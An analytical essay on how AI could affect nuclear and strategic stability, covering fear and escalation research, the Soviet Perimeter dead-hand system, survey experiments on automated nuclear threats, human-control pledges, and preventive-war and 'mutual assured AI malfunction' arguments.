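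The effect of fear also depends on whether the danger comes from chance or from another person. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, made volunteers fearful or angry by having them write about an emotion, then let them play for substantial amounts of real money. The fearful players took fewer risks than the angry ones in lotteries, but more when the outcome depended on what another player did. The safe choice in the game with another player was to refuse to cooperate, so taking a risk meant relying on that player, which is nearly the opposite of a pre-emptive attack.

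*Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) used a group version of the button game, which is built around pre-emption. Players who faced a possible threat reported intense fear, and also hope, but in the first experiment they were no more likely to strike first.

Wake and colleagues found that studies rarely separate anxiety from fear and that the questionnaires mix words such as "scared" and "worried". The studies in their review also tested emotions unrelated to the choice at hand, such as fear from a film clip before a gamble, whereas a leader's anxiety about a rival's AI would be about the decision itself. The leader might also be angry, particularly after an attack that had killed people, in which case Lerner and Keltner's results would suggest more risk-taking.

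### Whether uncertainty provokes or restrains

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, James Johnson argues that AI worsens three things that the political scientist Barry Posen blamed for inadvertent escalation: the security dilemma, the fog of war (the confusion and poor information of a conflict) and military plans that favour attack. For example, some command systems control both nuclear and conventional forces. If one state used AI-assisted cyberattacks against such a system to win a conventional battle, its rival might think the attacker was trying to disarm it and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

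Johnson also expects disinformation to add to the uncertainty. In 2018, people in Hawaii received a mistaken alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. Johnson imagines North Korea sending false alerts like this on purpose, or a third party spreading false reports of a missile launch to start a war between others.

Johnson's main real-world example is weaker. After a suicide bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2019, India launched an air strike on Pakistan. Johnson says disinformation on social media helped bring the two countries close to war, but the bombing gave India's government a strong motive to retaliate even without false posts. Johnson acknowledges that the effect of such techniques in a nuclear crisis is untested.

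In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz takes these dangers seriously but also gives reasons to expect restraint. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work, so the known faults of AI may make both more careful. That argument is mostly about a government's own AI, while on the rival's AI, Horowitz stresses how hard a disarming attack would be. To destroy B's mobile launchers, A would have to track all of them at once, send their locations to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while B tried to hide them. Underwater drones hunting missile submarines would be limited by battery power and communication. Horowitz thinks an attacker with so many ways to fail is likely to hesitate.

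Suppose B has 20 launchers and A's software has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). If B had five launchers, it would be about 59%. This fits SIPRI researchers' view that smaller arsenals are in more danger.

Johnson and Horowitz could both be right about the same crisis. One state might hold back because it doubts its own AI, while its rival panics because it can't see those doubts. The rival's confidence in its ability to retaliate then becomes crucial. Horowitz expects governments confident they can retaliate to take fewer risks with their own AI, and thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted to automate.

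Both games offer evidence on this disagreement, but neither settles it. The CSIS game gave both countries a second-strike capability, so it tested an unknown AI in conditions Horowitz would expect to be the least dangerous. The cyber game was a harder test of restraint because the vulnerability threatened a team's ability to retaliate at all. The teams with only that vulnerability still didn't use nuclear weapons first. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that there was not yet enough empirical evidence to decide between the competing arguments about AI and nuclear stability.

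Horowitz also expects the danger to change over time, because people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and later about as much as it deserves. On this view, the early period is the most dangerous, because a government may take chances in a crisis if it overestimates what its AI can see.

### The Chinese firms that tracked American forces

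There is little direct evidence that officials are anxious about a rival's AI. Lushenko's survey of American officers found few signs of such anxiety. The Soviet fears of 1983 are much better documented, but they mainly concerned missiles and the balance of power.

In a more recent example, posts on Chinese and Western social media around the start of the war with Iran showed American aircraft carriers on their way to the Middle East and counted the types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Many of the images came from MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou that uses AI to analyse satellite pictures and public data on ships and flights, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. The company holds a certificate that military suppliers need, but isn't part of China's military. Jing'an Technology, also in Hangzhou,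 said it had located more than 100 American warships in a few days. It also published what it claimed was a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers, then deleted it.

American officials and intelligence experts disagreed about how serious the threat was. Officials doubted that the companies could intercept the bombers' communications. One official told the newspaper that the main concern was China's intent, "even if the capability isn't there yet". The House committee on China called the threat "imminent". Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspected that the publicity was partly a response to pressure on Chinese intelligence after the American operation to capture Venezuela's president surprised Beijing.

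These reactions show concern, but they are weak evidence of anxiety that might start a war. Members of Congress and officials may have political reasons to emphasise a threat, and the companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate what they can do. The United States was not in a crisis with China at the time, and no one in the report suggested attacking anyone.

The case shows how software can unsettle a rival once its results are public. American commanders couldn't inspect MizarVision's code, but they could compare its pictures with where their ships had been. That would reduce their uncertainty about how good the published work was, but they still wouldn't know what China's armed forces could do with better satellites and secret data. A government that wants to deter a rival may welcome the rival's unease, but the rival may prepare for more than the software can do.

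Finding an aircraft carrier is also much easier than finding every nuclear missile submarine. Public tracking of carriers gives the United States little reason to fear for its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it would raise *F* only modestly in the threshold model. A smaller nuclear power that saw similar pictures of its mobile launchers would have more to fear.

When a reporter asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether adversaries were giving Iran intelligence, he said the United States knew of some cases and that "ultimately we move things around". That was a sensible precaution during a war with Iran, but in a crisis with China, ships that moved to avoid Chinese tracking could look to Beijing as if they were preparing to attack.

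## Automated nuclear retaliation and the pledges of human control

Sometimes a government wants its rival to fear its automated weapons. A nuclear-armed state could announce that a computer will launch its missiles if the other side crosses a certain line, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel to show that he can't swerve. No state is known to have made such a threat. The Soviet Union built the closest real system in the 1980s, for a different purpose.

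### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter, which Americans often call Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Its purpose was to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, gave more detail in interviews after the Cold War. The steps were roughly these:

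1. During a crisis, someone in authority switched the system on. In peacetime it lay mostly dormant.
2. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure had to indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If it found none, it treated the leaders as dead.
4. It then passed launch authority to the people on duty in a protected bunker.
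5. They sent the order. Special rockets would fly over the country and transmit it to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter was only semi-automatic, since one person had to switch it on and others had to send the order. The officers in the bunker could have refused, but it's hard to say how likely that was. They would have had evidence of nuclear explosions above them and nobody senior to ask.

Perimeter was less prone to false alarms than a warning satellite because its sensors detected ground shaking and radiation. Sunlight on clouds, the usual explanation for the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, causes neither. A nuclear accident was a more worrying possibility. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near Moscow while the system was on, it could have met both of Perimeter's conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting the link to the leaders, although no enemy had attacked.

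### Reasons for and against a dead hand

An enemy that can kill a country's leaders before they give an order might hope to escape retaliation. Perimeter would have removed that hope if the enemy had known about it, but the Soviet government kept it secret, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. Because a secret system can't deter an enemy, Perimeter may have been meant partly for the Soviet leaders themselves. Yarynich told *Wired* magazine that it was meant to restrain hotheads. A leader with ten minutes to judge an uncertain warning could afford to wait, because the country would still retaliate if the warning was true and the attack killed its leaders.

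If Yarynich was right, Perimeter made crises more stable. But he had helped build it, and no known record shows that a Soviet leader waited because of it.

The United States relied on people to solve the same problem. From 1961 to 1990 it always had a command aircraft in the air, with a general on board who could send launch orders if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the country now needs its own dead hand. Supporters of automation point to hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, which could leave leaders too little time to respond to a first strike.

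The main objection to automated retaliation is that fewer people can stop a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a system based on machine learning would be harder to understand than one with fixed rules like Perimeter's, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. Hackers might also start a war by deceiving the system, or disable it before an attack. Even trying to disable it defensively could go wrong. Perimeter treated silence from the Soviet leadership as evidence that they were dead, so an enemy who cut their communications to prevent a launch would have met one of the conditions for launching.

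### A threat that a computer would carry out

Perimeter was a defensive system, built for retaliation, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that a state could also use automation to get away with aggression. Suppose Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and threatens nuclear war if NATO intervenes. The threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring nuclear retaliation on Russia. An automated threat might be easier to believe, because the prospect of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

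Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch, while in the other, Russia's AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

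Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, and said whether they would support British military action alongside NATO. In the first two surveys, each person read one version, chosen at random. The third survey was of Members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order because there were few of them.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
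|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for military action | Down | No statistically significant change | Down about 9 percentage points |
| Estimated chance of a mistaken launch if NATO holds back | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant change |

The first survey told people in the automated version that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might let a person override it. The weaker result in the second survey may therefore mean that people back down mainly when they think nobody can stop the machine.

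Even in the first survey, 42% to 47% of people still supported military action, whether or not the threat was automated. Strong opposition was 20% when the threat was automated and 10.9% when it wasn't. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), also compares these explicit threats with an ambiguous one, which was less credible and less effective. Some of an automated threat's effect may therefore come from stating the threat clearly.

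### Why a threat that can misfire may not work

A threat gives its target a reason to back down only if backing down makes the target safer. Let *q₁* be the chance of a Russian nuclear strike if NATO intervenes and *q₀* the chance if it holds back. Let *L* be the loss from such a strike and *C* the cost of abandoning Estonia. Holding back is better when:

(q₁ − q₀) × L > C

Automation raises *q₁*, which helps Russia, but it also raises *q₀*, because a faulty system might launch even if NATO does nothing. In the first survey, people's average estimate of *q₁* rose by 12.3 points and their estimate of a mistaken launch rose by slightly more, so the difference between the two hardly changed. These figures suggest that automation made the world look more dangerous without giving NATO a better reason to give way.

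This calculation is rough because it combines averages from two separate questions. Opposition to military action did rise in that survey, perhaps because people reacted to the overall danger without comparing their options. They may also have assumed that Putin would switch the system off once NATO gave way. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help the side making the threat. That would make sense if an accident were less likely when NATO held back, for example because fewer of its aircraft would fly where Russian sensors might mistake them for an attack.

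The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They didn't think the automated threat was more likely to lead to deliberate or accidental nuclear use, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. They may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for yielding to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary threat. A third possibility is that reading both versions led some MPs to look for a difference between them. If automation had no effect, a result this strong would occur by chance about one time in 50. That's fairly good evidence from 117 people, but the MPs also answered other questions on which automation made no clear difference.

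In all three surveys, intelligence agencies settled whether the system existed and was switched on. A real target would have to decide this for itself, and its doubt may be the biggest obstacle to such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a partly credible claim may be enough, because even a small chance that a computer controls nuclear weapons is alarming. They also note that leaders may refuse to give up so much control. That reluctance is probably the best protection against automated threats, but a leader who expects to lose power or a war might be less reluctant.

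### If both sides automate

An automated threat works because the other side can still back down. Suppose Russia's computer will launch nuclear weapons if NATO aircraft attack, and NATO's will launch if Russian troops cross a certain river. If both governments switch on their systems in the same hour, both give up the ability to stop a launch, and a Russian battalion that crosses the river by mistake could start a nuclear war that neither government chose.

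Having two systems also raises the risk of a mistaken launch. If each has a 1% chance of launching by mistake in any one crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over ten crises is about 10% with one system (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 18% with two (1 − 0.99²⁰). The percentages are invented, but a second system roughly doubles any small risk. A mistaken launch is also more dangerous when the other side has an automated system. A president who sees a single missile might suspect an accident and telephone Moscow, but an automated system would treat the missile as an attack and retaliate as designed.

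The target of an automated threat might also try to destroy or hack the system. In the cyber game that Schneider and colleagues ran, teams with secret access to the enemy's nuclear command often planned to use that access. A government that believed its enemy's computer was unreliable would have an even stronger reason to attack the system, because it would be in danger even if it gave in to the threat.

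### Which states have promised human control

Most nuclear-armed states that have spoken about automated launch have rejected it. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Two months earlier, China had declined to join about 60 countries in endorsing a broader document on military AI that included the same principle.

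The 2022 promise is wider than the Lima statement because, read literally, it also covers "informing" a decision, which should include warning and intelligence. The Lima statement mentions only the decision itself. Neither defines what a person must know or be able to do to count as being in control.

Schwartz and Horowitz list these four states as having made some public commitment and say that Russia hasn't. Their list doesn't include the other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Russia's lack of a commitment matters because it is the state in their scenario and the only one known to have built a system like Perimeter, which may still be active in some form.

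In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution introduced by Mexico on the dangers of using AI in nuclear command systems. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. American policy already favoured human control, so the American vote suggests that a government can accept the principle without wanting other states to define it.

US law has also changed since Lima. The annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 states as national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for people to act before anyone can carry out a president's nuclear order. It sets no penalty for violating this policy. A stricter bill from 2023 would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress didn't pass it.

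### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, a few days after CNN revealed the Chinese ship incident. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

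The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, while the Chinese one calls it AI. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both statements don't define "incident", which could mean a hacked model, a drone that attacks the wrong ship or a false intelligence report. A government might readily report a hacked model, but reporting the false cargo finding would have meant telling Beijing about a secret plan to board a Chinese ship.

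In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

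The first version would seem to forbid an air-defence battery from firing in automatic mode, which both countries would probably find unacceptable. The second would allow it unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The two leaders' discussion of the matter is still useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. China declined a call from the Pentagon after the 2023 balloon incident, so having officials who already know each other and have tested the phone line may matter more than having the line itself.

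On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposal covers AI in general, and Burnham's main warning was about systems that improve themselves without human direction. Disclosure and independent checks could make a promise of human control more meaningful, but armed forces usually resist both. The G20 also leaves out some nuclear-armed states, including North Korea and Pakistan.

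### What a promise about the last decision leaves out

The decision-makers in the Chinese ship incident held mistaken beliefs, but people made every decision, so even a boarding would have complied with the Shenzhen understanding under either of Bessent's versions of it.

The same could happen with nuclear weapons. Software might flag a launch, summarise the evidence and offer the president three responses. The president would make the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but without knowing what the software had left out. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to it. He also warns of automation bias and of menus of options that omit creative solutions.

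A promise that covers only nuclear command systems would miss much military AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their article from two years earlier on AI and nuclear weapons. They found that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command systems from cyberattack. They saw modest progress towards human control and called China's statement a valuable first step, but said much work remained.

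These findings are reassuring about machines that launch missiles, but less so about AI's influence on the advice leaders receive. A president in a nuclear crisis would ask what the enemy's army, ships and leaders were doing, and the answers would come largely from ordinary intelligence staffs, which are the ones adopting AI fastest.

### Whether AI could give leaders more time

Keeping AI out of nuclear warning systems might not be safer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could reduce false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor from unusual readings.

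In June 1980, a failed computer chip made American warning displays show incoming Soviet missiles. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles, a check that software could make in seconds.

Assessing warnings faster could give a leader more time to decide. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, satellites need 2 minutes to detect them, staff need 8 to assess the warning, and forces need 10 to receive and carry out an order. The leader has 10 minutes left to decide. If software cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, the leader has 16. But a government could also use the extra 6 minutes to launch sooner.

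In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) doubts that such benefits will outweigh the dangers, because the benefits depend on transparent algorithms, shared protocols and mutual trust, which rival nuclear powers seldom have. Rivals may also mean different things by deterrence. Russian doctrine treats it as a continuous effort in peace and war that combines military and other pressure. A Western system trained on Western assumptions might therefore classify a Russian nuclear exercise as preparation for an attack when Moscow intended it as a warning. Zatsepina offers a conceptual analysis and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI.

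The objection about trust is strongest for software that interprets a rival's intentions. A country doesn't need its enemy's cooperation to find a broken chip or train software to tell rocket exhaust from sunlight, and engineers can test whether the software gets those tasks right. But software learns from past cases, and the Soviet satellites of 1983 were new, so nobody had yet collected examples of the reflections that caused their false alarm. Designers also face a trade-off, because a filter that rejects more false alarms may also reject a real attack.

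### Why software is hard to verify

Software is much harder to inspect than missiles. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026, each side could visit the other's bases and check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. But a government could show inspectors one program, then install another on the same computers after they left. A system that requires a person's permission may need only a small change to act without it. No government would willingly let a rival study its nuclear command software, because the rival might find a way to disable it.

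Reading a launch system's code wouldn't show whether a person really controls it. An officer who must press a button within 20 seconds, and has always pressed it in training, is formally in control but may press it without deliberating. An inspector would need to know what the officer sees, how much time the officer has, and what happens to officers who refuse.

Secrecy weakens both promises of human control and threats to give it up, but it weakens promises more. A 10% chance that Russia has switched on an automated system might be enough to frighten NATO. If Russia promised not to build one and NATO was 90% sure the promise was honest, the remaining 10% chance might still frighten NATO.

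Promises may still discourage the kind of threat that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. A state can build an automated system in secret, but it can't use the system to frighten anyone without announcing it. A government that had promised human control would have to break its word in public to make such a threat, and it might lose allies as a result. China's statement therefore has some value even though nobody can inspect Chinese software, and a similar statement from Russia would too.

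Kimball recommends technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Each country could benefit from building these even if it couldn't verify the other's. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Some steps in that direction are easier to verify than code. If a country stores its warheads several hours' drive from its missiles, no program can launch a nuclear strike with them within minutes, and satellites may be able to detect the trucks bringing the two together. But moving the warheads in a crisis, even as a precaution, could set off a security dilemma.

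## Fear that a rival will gain a decisive AI lead

Storing warheads apart from their missiles gives leaders more time in a crisis, but it does little to reassure leaders who expect no immediate attack and instead fear what a rival's AI will be able to do next year. Leaders who think the balance of power is about to turn against them for good may prefer to fight while they still have a chance of winning. Some German generals reasoned this way in 1914 because they expected Russia's army and railways to be far stronger by 1917, though historians disagree about how much this influenced the decision to go to war.

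Leaders have said that AI could bring such a change. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Donald Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Politicians also use slogans like these to build support for AI at home, so these statements are weak evidence that either man would go to war over AI.

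### Why a rising power can't promise restraint

War destroys lives and property, so two governments could nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave several reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. One is the *commitment problem*, in which a state that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it won't use its strength later. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that a large, fast shift in power can lead to war even if neither side misunderstands the other.

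Suppose states A and B both claim a region worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units in a war, whoever won. Today each has a 50% chance of winning, so a war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to B. But A has an ambitious AI programme, and B's leaders expect it to cut their chance of winning to 20% by next year. A could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and would accept nothing less in talks. That would leave B with at most 30, so B does better by fighting now for an expected 40.

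Both A and B would prefer a lasting deal that gave 55 to A and 45 to B, because a war today is worth only 40 to each of them. A might sincerely offer such a deal, but B's leaders know that A could expect 70 from a war next year and that no court could hold A to its promise.

With a smaller shift in power, B would wait:

| B's chance of winning next year | Most that B can keep in peace | Value to B of war now | Better choice for B |
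|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 45% | 55 | 40 | Wait |
| 35% | 45 | 40 | Wait |
| 30% | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 20% | 30 | 40 | Fight |

B fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 20 percentage points. That matches the 20 units the two sides save by not fighting:

100 × (chance now − chance next year) > A's cost of war + B's cost of war

The table shows the best terms B could hope for. If A bargains hard next year, a smaller shift could be enough.

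B's leaders may also doubt that the shift will happen. If they think A's programme has a 50% chance of cutting their odds to 20% and will otherwise change nothing, their average odds are 35% and they should wait. They should fight only if they think the programme is more than two-thirds likely to succeed. Whether the programme leads to war could therefore depend on how likely B's leaders think it is to succeed.

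The speed of the decline also matters. If B's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% over six years, the loss is 5 points a year, and A can make up for each year's loss with a concession that year. If the whole fall comes in one year, no concession that A could keep to would be large enough.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons increase the losses from war. If each side would lose 100 in a war, their combined losses of 200 would exceed the value of the region, and no shift in power could make fighting worthwhile. AI would have to remove the danger of nuclear retaliation before war could become attractive again.

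Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming attack reliable. Like Horowitz, he thinks such an attack could fail in too many ways. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, argues that it would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. He can't see how even *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) could reliably estimate the chance of success. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Near-perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough either, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country in advance.

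Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, AI could make a country much richer without letting it conquer a nuclear power. War would still be possible. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger one.

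Leaders may not share his confidence, and Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that mistaken beliefs matter too. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

The contributors also disagree about how fast the race should go. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of guessing before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks haste leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Powell's argument is another reason to worry about haste, because a fast race shortens the period of guessing but also makes power shift more quickly.

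### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They argue that states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

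The argument starts from a race to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. The state that wins could dominate all the others if it keeps control of its AI, and would put everyone in danger if it doesn't. Rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. They also have the means, because a large AI project needs data centres, a great deal of electricity, and staff whom spies can recruit or blackmail. A government that understands this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and so not make one.

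The possible responses form a ladder:

1. *Espionage.* Spies find out what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
2. *Covert sabotage.* An insider or a hacker quietly tampers with the training, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. *Open cyberattack.* Hackers disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station.
4. *Physical attack.* Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
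5. *Wider hostilities.* The state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a larger war. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

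*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the plan (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction. The analogy fails in an important respect, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would attack a rival that had only built something. MAIM is therefore a standing threat of preventive attack.

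### Why the threat of sabotage might fail

The threat works only if each side can tell how far the other's AI has advanced. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that assessments of AI's abilities are often wrong. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on espionage for this information, and suggest that AI systems could inspect a project without revealing its secrets. Espionage may well work against private companies. Inspections are further off, since rivals would first have to agree to them and trust the inspecting software.

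It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Nobody has settled when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The experts who wrote for Kreps and colleagues' collection each used their own definition of AGI. One possible trigger is AI that improves itself with little human help. But AI coding agents are already crucial to building new AI, so a company could reach that point gradually, with no single day on which a rival ought to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that states need to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones. Announcing an exact limit could help, but the rival would then also know how far it can safely go.

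Sabotage may also only delay a rival's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising strategy but an implausible way to stop AI progress permanently. Attacks on nuclear programmes give this some support. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, but Iran kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a larger programme in secret. Neither attack started a war, which is some evidence that states can keep such attacks limited. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China do.

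The most serious objection is that the threat could start the war it is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, states could threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also raises the concern that a government might think it could contain a limited strike, and might be readier to launch a non-nuclear one because full-scale retaliation seems less likely. In the example of A and B, if the two sides would lose only 5 points in total from sabotage and it was sure to work, B would have a reason to attack over any shift of more than 5 points. A might then respond much more violently than B expected, particularly if A's armed forces used the same data centres.

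Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reasonably answer that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Governments that fear a rival's AI will think about sabotage whether or not anyone names it, so it may be safer to discuss the limits beforehand. That is a good argument for planning but a weaker one for relying on threatening sabotage, because a government can prepare for sabotage by others without promising to commit it.

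Other writers want to reduce the fear itself. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

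*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the commitment problem by asking how the United States could assure its adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage against them. If adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain and use such an advantage, a believable promise would be hard to make and might need technical breakthroughs. According to the paper, they would more realistically be unsure, and smaller reassurances could then keep them from attacking. In the example, B attacks only if it puts the danger above two-thirds, so A could prevent an attack by lowering B's estimate from, say, 70% to 60%, without having to convince B that its AI programme was harmless.

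### When a state might attack over AI

The most direct study of this question is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which Burdette and Demelash develop a framework of what pushes states towards preventive war and apply it to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios. It finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

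In most discussions of MAIM, the state that is behind attacks. RAND's result probably differs partly because a state with a working AGI knows what it has and may for a while have better weapons than anyone else. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival over a technology that might prove less powerful than feared. The closest precedent, the US monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, is mildly reassuring. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but President Truman didn't.

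According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND concluded that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter pointed out that, as a result, experts who convince officials of AI's importance may also make them more willing to fight over it. However, RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the work, says that uncertainty could push leaders either way, as in the first-strike calculation. The analysis doesn't show which effect would be stronger in a real government.

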